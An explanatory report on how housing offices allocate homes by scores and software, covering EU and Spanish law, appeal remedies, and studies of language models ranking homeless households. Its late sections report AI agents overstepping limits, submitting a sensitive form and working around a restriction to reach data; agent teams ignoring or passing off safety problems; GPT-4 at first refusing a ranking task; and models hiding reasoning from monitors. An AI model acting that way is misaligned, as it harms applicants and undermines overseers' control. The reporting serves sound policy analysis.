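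A useful one-sentence explanation for someone in Ruth's position would be "You would have qualified if we had counted your hospital stay as part of your homelessness." She could dispute that the same afternoon. Rank is harder to explain because it depends on other people's data, which the office must protect. But the office could tell her, without identifying anyone, that the last person to get a one-bedroom flat had 12 points and that she has 11.

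The GDPR also gives people the right to see their data and have errors corrected, whether or not the decision was automated. European applicants therefore have fairly strong rights to learn the reasons for a decision and see the data behind it, but weaker rights to a remedy.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers housing allocation

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Its list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant or withdraw them. The list does not name housing, but the Act's preamble counts "social and housing assistance" among these services, so the Act very probably covers a model that determines who gets a public home. This seems to hold even if the model only ranks people who are already eligible, because their rank decides to whom the authority grants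 the home.

A better argument for many councils is that their software isn't AI. The Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, such as an ordinary points scheme. Allegheny County's model would be covered if it were in Europe. A questionnaire like LA HAT is hard to classify, since a statistical procedure chose the points but a clerk can add them up on paper. An applicant's rights under the Act could depend on how the developers set the points, although badly set points do the same harm either way.

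Three articles of the EU AI Act matter most for the systems it covers. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and ignore or stop the system. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system, including what will happen if things go wrong and how people can complain. Article 86 gives an affected person a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, but not a right to a new decision.

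Applicants will have to wait for most of this. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it sooner. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. For at least the next year, the GDPR is the more practical basis for a challenge.

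### Spain's ruling on source code

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court gave outsiders a different kind of right when it ordered the government to give Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, the source code of a program called BOSCO. The program checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio had found that it turned down some people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the code in 2018. The government refused, and two lower courts agreed with it, citing intellectual property and security.

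Under this ruling, a watchdog can look for faults in a rule without finding a family willing to fight its own case for years. The ruling goes further than the Dutch judgment on SyRI, which left open the possibility of keeping a model secret if it was independently inspected. But BOSCO's code contains the rule because BOSCO applies fixed legal conditions. A trained model's code would show how it calculates a score, but not why a hospital stay counts for more than an arrest, unless the authority also released the weights and described the training data. The code also would not contain the clerk's mistake in Ruth's file.

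### How many people appeal, and how many win

HUD requires an appeal process in coordinated entry but does not publish how often people use it, and there seem to be no other national figures. The same appears to be true of informal reviews for voucher applicants. Alameda County's access points must log every grievance, yet the grievance chapter of Homebase's evaluation gives no count. In *FY2425 Alameda County Coordinated Entry Evaluation Response* (Fellers, Guttirez and Kasdin, 2026), the county has since promised to report grievances and their outcomes twice a year, including complaints that never reach its own staff. Hennepin County's policy is to report numbers, types and outcomes every month, but these reports go to its leadership committees.

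England's official data on homelessness reviews are not much better. *Solving Housing Disputes*, by the legal reform charity JUSTICE, called on the housing ministry (MHCLG) to publish the number of reviews and the share that overturn the first decision in its official statistics. MHCLG's description of *Statutory homelessness in England* (2025) lists assessments, activities under various duties and temporary accommodation, but not reviews.

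Even when appeal success rates are available, they do not show on their own whether appeals work. Suppose an office wrongly passes over 50 people in a year. Ten of them appeal and eight win. The success rate is 80%, but the office has corrected only 16% of its errors. Another office might have a success rate of 10% because it tells everyone how to appeal and many people with correct scores do so. To distinguish between the two, an auditor would need to check a random sample of people who did not appeal.

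### What the winner can get

Moving an applicant up to their correct rank moves others down. Suppose an office has 100 vacancies in a year and has let 15 of them when it discovers that Ruth should have been sixtieth. If it restores her rank, 44 people are still ahead of her, and everyone behind her waits for one more letting. Only the person who would have got the hundredth home misses out that year. That person should have been 101st and was in line for a home only because of the mistake, so the loss, though real, is hard to call unfair.

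Giving Ruth the next vacancy instead would move her ahead of 44 people with stronger claims, which is right only if her turn has already passed. That is the case in San Luis Obispo, where people who appeal had reached the front of the list before a provider refused them. Anyone who wins an appeal there gets the next vacancy in the same building or, if the building has filled up, the top place for the next home in their score range.

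An office could also hold homes back for people who win appeals. Suppose it sets aside five of the year's 100 vacancies at the start of January. Three appeals succeed, after three, six and nine months, and the office lets the other two homes at the end of December. The five homes would stand empty for a combined 42 months. A new vacancy arises about every four days, so the three winners could have had the next one almost at once. Keeping homes empty makes sense only for types that rarely come up. If the office lets four wheelchair-accessible flats a year, someone who loses one through an error may wait three months for another.

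Reserving five offers for people who win appeals is better than keeping five homes empty for them. The office plans to let 95 homes from the list and offers up to five other vacancies to people as they win their appeals. Any of these five offers left at the end of the year go to people on the list.

Five offers will not go far if the fault is in the rule. Suppose the software mishandles hospital stays and so excludes 20 people who should have been among the 100. If nobody notices, the office houses the 80 others and then 20 people from further down. What it can do about this depends on who finds the fault, and when:

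| What happens | Wrongly excluded people housed that year | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | 0 | 20 |
| Four of the 20 appeal and win | 4 | 16 |
| The office finds the fault after 95 lettings and uses the five offers | 5 | 15 |
| The office finds the fault after 60 lettings and corrects the whole list | 20 | 0 |

The approach in the last row works because the first 60 homes went to people who would have got one that year anyway, though somewhat later. The remaining 40 are enough for the 20 others who would have got one anyway and the 20 people who were excluded. From the 81st letting onwards, every home goes to someone who would not have had one under the correct rule, and the office can't take it back. A group review in the summer can therefore house more of the excluded people than a generous appeal process in December.

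### Individual appeals and group challenges

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems blur the line American law draws between deciding a person's case, for which there are hearings, and making a general rule, for which there is public consultation. A programmer who mistranslates a regulation has in effect made a new rule without consulting anyone. Citron therefore wanted protections of both kinds. Systems should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and hearing officers should learn about automation bias and explain why they relied on the computer. Agencies should let the public examine the software's rules, and should test the software before and during use.

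A housing office's audit trail would have to include the list as it stood on the day of each offer. Without that, nobody can work out which 20 people the hospital rule excluded, or where they would have been on it.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that the United States should give individuals a general right to contest significant decisions made by AI, and compares existing rights of this kind. Some, like the right to dispute a credit card bill under American law, set out exact steps and deadlines. Others, like the one in the GDPR, only require that people be able to contest a decision, and leave the organisation to work out how. Some also define what a person must show to win, while others are purely procedural.

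By that comparison, Alameda's policy sets exact steps for the early stages but has almost no standards for judging the decision itself, and it does not define what makes a prioritisation wrong. For people with little time and no lawyer, exact steps seem better than a vague standard, which an office can satisfy with a form that nobody reads. But steps without such standards lead to appeals like LAHSA's, in which the reviewer checks the procedure and does not answer the applicant's complaint.

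The main objection to relying on individual appeals is that they favour people with good support. In San Luis Obispo the case manager has to bring the appeal, and in San Francisco only a professional can ask for a review of a low score. Suppose ten of the 20 excluded people have an active caseworker and ten do not, and all four who appeal come from the first ten. The appeals make the allocation more accurate, but they give a remedy to 40% of the well-supported group and to none of the others, although the same fault affected all 20.

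This objection is a good reason not to depend on appeals, but they are still worth keeping because they can correct one-off mistakes and may provide the first clue that a rule is wrong. The office should also use each successful appeal to help people who did not bring one. When Ruth shows that the office has miscoded her hospital stay, it should search the database for every other stay of under 90 days that staff recorded as an exit, and correct those too.

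Each entry in Alameda County's grievance logs must record the main concern, the part of coordinated entry involved and the action taken. Similar complaints about hospital stays would therefore be easy to spot, even if they came from three different access points, but the policy requires the county to review the logs only once a year.

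## Tests of language models and AI agents in housing casework

A language model is software, trained on huge amounts of text, that reads and writes ordinary prose. The housing scores described so far use only tick boxes, dates and codes, but a language model can also work with a caseworker's notes, a doctor's letter or Ruth's own account of her year. It could read a year of grievance logs in minutes and pick out complaints about hospital stays. An AI agent is a language model connected to other software. It might look up records, write a case note, fill in a form or email a landlord, and it can choose the order of these steps.

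A clerk can check a fixed score by adding up the points, and the same answers always give the same total. A language model usually produces text partly by random draws, so it may rank Ruth ahead of another applicant in the morning and behind him in the afternoon, although neither file has changed.

### Ranking households in St. Louis

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on data about homeless households in St. Louis. They worried that staff under pressure would simply ask a chatbot who should go first, a practice they call "vibe prioritization".

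Their first experiment used ten published pairs of household profiles that 458 online participants had judged in an earlier study. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had to choose which household in each pair would get transitional housing and which would get emergency shelter. In some versions, the researchers also gave the models a prediction of how likely each household was to become homeless again within two years. They put each question to each model ten times.

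When given only the predictions, seven of the eight models favoured the household with the lower risk of becoming homeless again. The eighth, GPT-3.5, chose the higher-risk household about 94% of the time. An office that replaced one model with another could therefore reverse its priorities without changing its written policy.

When the models saw the household details but no prediction, each tended to repeat its choice for a given pair. But a model might favour the needier household in one pair and the household more likely to succeed in another. The human participants, who had no experience of housing work, had been similarly mixed. GPT-4 at first refused to choose, on the grounds that it was not qualified. The researchers repeated the request until it answered, as staff in a busy office might well do.

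The second experiment used real questionnaires from 2021 to 2024, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To keep the answers confidential, the researchers used only two small models that they could run on their own computers, one from the Llama family and one from DeepSeek. The ranking worked like this:

1. The software picked about 40% of all possible pairs at random, or some 21,000 pairs for the single adults.
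2. The model read both households' answers and chose which to prioritise for transitional housing.
3. A standard method combined the choices into one ranking, in which a household gains most from beating others that rank high themselves.
4. The researchers ran the whole procedure again with the same model and compared the two rankings.

The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The last two rows have one figure for each run.

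| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first run against second | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first run against second | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama against VI-SPDAT | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek against VI-SPDAT | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Suppose an office has homes for the top tenth of the single adults, about 32 people. If the two rankings are related in the usual bell-curve way, a correlation of 0.25 means that only about six of the 32 would also be in the top tenth on the second run, compared with three by chance alone. This is close to a lottery, except that applicants don't have equal chances and aren't told that luck is involved.

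Some of the instability probably comes from the method, because each run compared a different random set of pairs. But the models also responded to different facts each time. Sleeping in a car, as Ruth does, moved a single adult slightly one way in Llama's first ranking and slightly the other way in its second. Unanswered questions also affected the rankings, so a person could move up or down just because she would not discuss her past with a stranger.

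Disagreeing with the VI-SPDAT is not a serious failing, since the Los Angeles audit found its scores barely better than guessing. Pokharel and colleagues also checked how well each ranking predicted who had actually received intensive housing help. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT had an AUC of 0.69, Llama's rankings 0.62, and DeepSeek's 0.51 and 0.52. For families and young people, no ranking scored above 0.57. This comparison favours the VI-SPDAT, because staff were supposed to use it when deciding who got this help. It also judges the rankings against past decisions, which depended heavily on which homes were free.

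The instruction given to the models mentioned household need and scarce resources, but it did not specify whether to put first the household at greatest risk or the one that would gain most. The low correlations may therefore result partly from this omission, and not only from the models' limitations. An office that typed a similar request into a chatbot would leave the most important choice in its allocation rule to the software.

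### Whether newer models are more consistent

The same team returned to the St. Louis records a year later. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, tested three small models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families and added a set of emergency room patients. This time they also counted contradictions. If a model prefers Ruth to Sam, Sam to Lee, and Lee to Ruth, no ranking can satisfy all three choices. Their measure of consistency compares the number of such circles with the largest number possible:

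consistency = 1 − circles found ÷ most circles possible

For a large group this is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of all sets of three that form a circle. A model that chose at random in every pair would produce circles in a quarter of the sets and score 0. A model with circles in 5% of the sets would score about 0.8.

Llama's judgments were the least contradictory in all four sets of records. Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run in all four sets, but its judgments were the most contradictory in three of them. An office that checked only contradictions or only agreement between runs would therefore choose a different model depending on which it checked. Making more comparisons brings the runs closer together but doesn't remove the contradictions, so a person's place may still depend on how the ranking method happens to resolve them.

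The check for contradictions needs only a small sample. Thirty people chosen at random make only 435 pairs, and on average they will show the same share of circles as the whole list. But a model could pass both checks perfectly while always putting one racial group last. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) tests for racial bias by giving models requests for aid that are identical except for the name, which signals race. The models rate the requests, rank them and divide $10,000 between them. A housing office could adapt this test using invented applicants.

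The inconsistency therefore persisted in 2026, at least in models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. There seems to be no published replication with a leading model. Larger models may be more consistent, since those in the first St. Louis experiment mostly repeated their choices for the same pair. That experiment gives less reason to expect different models to agree on whom to help first.

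The wording of a request can also affect a model's choices. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) used eight models as stand-ins for residents in an experiment about affordable housing. When three of them had to give a reason before choosing, the choices of all three changed. Asking for the reason afterwards made almost no difference for two of them. If the same happens in triage, an office that asks for reasons first, perhaps to help with appeals, will get a different list from one that asks for them later.

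### What housing bodies use now

The known uses of language models and AI agents in housing and homelessness services are mostly administrative. HUD planned to launch an AI tool on 30 September 2026 to examine how its grantees spend about $77 billion a year. According to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026), the tool is meant to collect the invoice or contract for every payment a grantee makes to a supplier. HUD's acting chief financial officer called a pilot with ten grantees a "great success".

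The tool reviews organisations, not applicants, but its mistakes could still harm applicants. If it wrongly flags a small charity's payments and HUD delays the next grant, the charity may have to stop taking referrals. FedScoop found that housing and technology experts worried about small grantees that could not afford to contest an AI error.

In Britain, Homeless Link, an umbrella body for homelessness charities, is adding AI to In-Form, its case management software. Housing Digital's *Homeless Link tests AI to ease admin burden* (2026) reports that three organisations are trying the first version, which is meant to reduce the time staff spend on case notes, referral forms and reports. Hundreds of organisations already use In-Form, so a new feature, whether successful or faulty, could spread quickly.

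No housing authority appears to have announced that it lets a language model rank applicants or decide applications, but this is only weak evidence that none does. HUD's grant tool was missing from the department's inventories of AI uses a week before its planned launch, and none of the dozens of housing organisations and think tanks that FedScoop contacted had heard of it. A caseworker can also paste a file into a chatbot without the office knowing.

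In *How AI could rewrite homelessness law*, Bains, a housing solicitor, warns that people who challenge an English council's homelessness decision may be unable to tell whether AI influenced it. The reviewing officer must by law reconsider the case independently. Bains would let AI assist the officer but would require the council to tell the applicant. The article does not show that councils already use AI in this way.

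### How a wrong note becomes a wrong decision

Safeguards should cover note-taking as well as decisions, because later decisions rely on the notes. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) points out that child welfare case notes can serve as evidence in legal proceedings. Housing notes can similarly end up in an appeal file.

Suppose Ruth tells her caseworker that after her two months in hospital she collected some clothes from her sister's house and went back to sleeping in her car. A small error could then travel a long way:

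1. A note-taking tool writes that Ruth "went to her sister's after discharge".
2. Her caseworker, who has 250 households, skims the note and approves it.
3. Weeks later, an agent prepares her file for an apartment reserved for chronically homeless people. It infers from the note that she lived with her sister and records an end to her homelessness.
4. The matching software finds two shorter spells of homelessness and filters her out.
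5. When she appeals, the reviewer finds a case note and a database entry that agree. They look like two pieces of evidence, but the second is a copy of the first.

The tool in step 1 only drafted a note, but Ruth lost the apartment because of it. Caseworkers also write wrong notes, but they were in the room and may remember what she said. If a tool makes a serious mistake in one note in a hundred, and Ruth's file contains 60 notes, there is a 45% chance that at least one has a serious mistake.

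Step 3 is also harder than it looks, because the agent has to find the relevant notes and understand why they matter. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested language models on the files of a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help caseworkers follow themes through a case, but they could not correctly identify which notes contained information about the agency's goals for a family, especially in complex cases. People who have been homeless for a long time often have complex files.

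A practical rule would let software draft anything but require a person to confirm any fact that affects eligibility or rank. The caseworker would not have to reread every note, because the software could show her the proposed date, the sentence it relied on and a question for Ruth: "Did you stay at your sister's, and for how long?"

### Records for an appeal

The rights to reasons and data that European law gives applicants are of little use if the office has not kept the information. To reconstruct what an agent did in Ruth's case, a reviewer would need at least these records:

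| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Model name and version, settings and instructions | Whether the office treated her differently from someone it assessed with another version |
| Inputs, exactly as they stood that day | Whether the model had her hospital dates |
| Sources consulted, including searches that found nothing | Whether it looked for hospital records or never tried |
| Actions taken, with times | What entered the end of her homelessness, and who received the wrong date |
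| Original output, and the version that staff approved | Whether the mistake came from the software or from the caseworker |

The reviewer can check a score by recalculating it, but if she ran the model again, a different answer would not prove that the first was wrong. She could instead run the saved inputs ten times. If the model recommends Ruth five times and the other applicant five times, the original recommendation was random and should be given no weight. This test needs the old version of the model, so the office's contract should require the supplier to keep it available until the time for appeals has passed.

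These records put privacy at risk. A full log might include a recording of Ruth describing an assault. The office should limit who can open the log, and should delete it once no appeal is possible.

The model's own explanation is a poor substitute for the log. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often use a second model to check that text for signs of problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

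AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. One is visible reasoning, since models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

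These tests did not involve housing, and summarising a file is much easier than the tasks that worry AISI. Still, a housing office should not treat a model's stated reasons as proof of why it recommended someone. Better evidence would be a record that the agent opened Ruth's hospital file at 10:42 and changed her status at 10:43.

### Agents that act, and teams of agents

A score can put Ruth in the wrong place, but an AI agent can also send information to other people. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, includes cases in which its Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases that it has found had minimal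 real-world impact.

The same kind of mistake could do more harm in housing. An agent helping Ruth update her address might also submit a form that withdraws her application, and she might learn of it only when she asks why nobody has called. The safest arrangement is to give the agent no permission to submit, withdraw or close anything until a person has approved that particular action. This protects applicants better than only instructing the agent to wait for approval.

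Offices may also divide the work among several agents, such as one each for intake, documents, eligibility and matching. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on software and consulting tasks that pitted safety or ethics against business goals. The teams often did worse on safety. In the software tasks, agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished product caused harm. When they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

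Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best results came from giving one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole product and the power to fix any part of it, together with a written safety specification. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the link between diffused responsibility and poor safety was clearer in one software task than in the other.

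In housing, this suggests that someone should check the whole path from Ruth's interview to the offer and have the authority to correct a record that another part of the system created. Leaving that job to an agent alone would be reckless before anyone has tested one in a housing office.

### Old failures and new ones

No trials of agents that allocate homes have been published, so any comparison with fixed scores must be inferred from the evidence above. Several familiar failures seem likely to recur. A vague instruction leaves the model to choose between risk and gain, much as a badly chosen target did in Allegheny County. Missing records can still distort a person's place in the queue. Automation bias may lead caseworkers to approve a fluent summary too readily. Applicants who never hear about a decision still cannot challenge it.

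Coaching would probably continue too. A caseworker might learn which phrases lead the model to assess a client's story more favorably, and nobody could publish a list of those phrases.

Other problems are mostly new. Two identical files can produce different results, which cannot happen with a fixed score. A supplier's update could reorder a whole waiting list overnight, even if the office has not changed its rules. An agent can also spread a mistake by writing it into other records and messages, so correcting Ruth's file might mean tracing everyone who received the wrong date.

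Diffused responsibility is only partly a new problem. Los Angeles and its homelessness agency blamed each other long before AI agents were available. Using more agents would create more points where a problem could arise without anyone taking responsibility for it, though a complete log could make it easier to find out where that happened.

### Faster help with documents and appeals

The case for these tools is strongest where they save time without deciding who gets a home. The Los Angeles policymakers Johnston and colleagues interviewed saw useful roles for AI in homeless services beyond matching. According to Homeless Link, frontline staff typically spend 30% to 50% of the working day on administration. In a 7.5-hour day, a tool that cut this by a third would free 45 to 75 minutes for clients.

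Documents are an obvious place to start, because in Los Angeles missing paperwork can delay a move for weeks after a match. An agent could list what Ruth still needs, fill in the request for her medical records and remind her caseworker when a document is about to expire. Ruth and her caseworker can correct any mistakes the agent makes on a draft form before anyone relies on it.

These tools could help even more with appeals. Overnight, software could compare hospital dates with recorded exits and list possible errors. In San Luis Obispo County, where a case manager has one business day to appeal a provider's refusal, an agent could draft the appeal within minutes and alert a colleague if the case manager is away. Applicants with no caseworker could use a similar tool, which might reduce the advantage of people with good support.

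Ruth would need to check such a draft carefully, because a false statement in it could damage her credibility. If easier drafting brought in many more appeals, the office would also need more reviewers, or longer waits for an answer would cancel out the time saved in writing.

These benefits are still mostly unproven. Homeless Link has described what it wants its tool to achieve but has not reported results. An office could test the tool by giving it to half its caseworkers, chosen at random, for six months, then comparing how long clients in each group take to complete their documents and how many errors an independent reader finds in a sample of each group's notes. It should also ask the clients whether the notes are true, since only they can say what happened after they left hospital.
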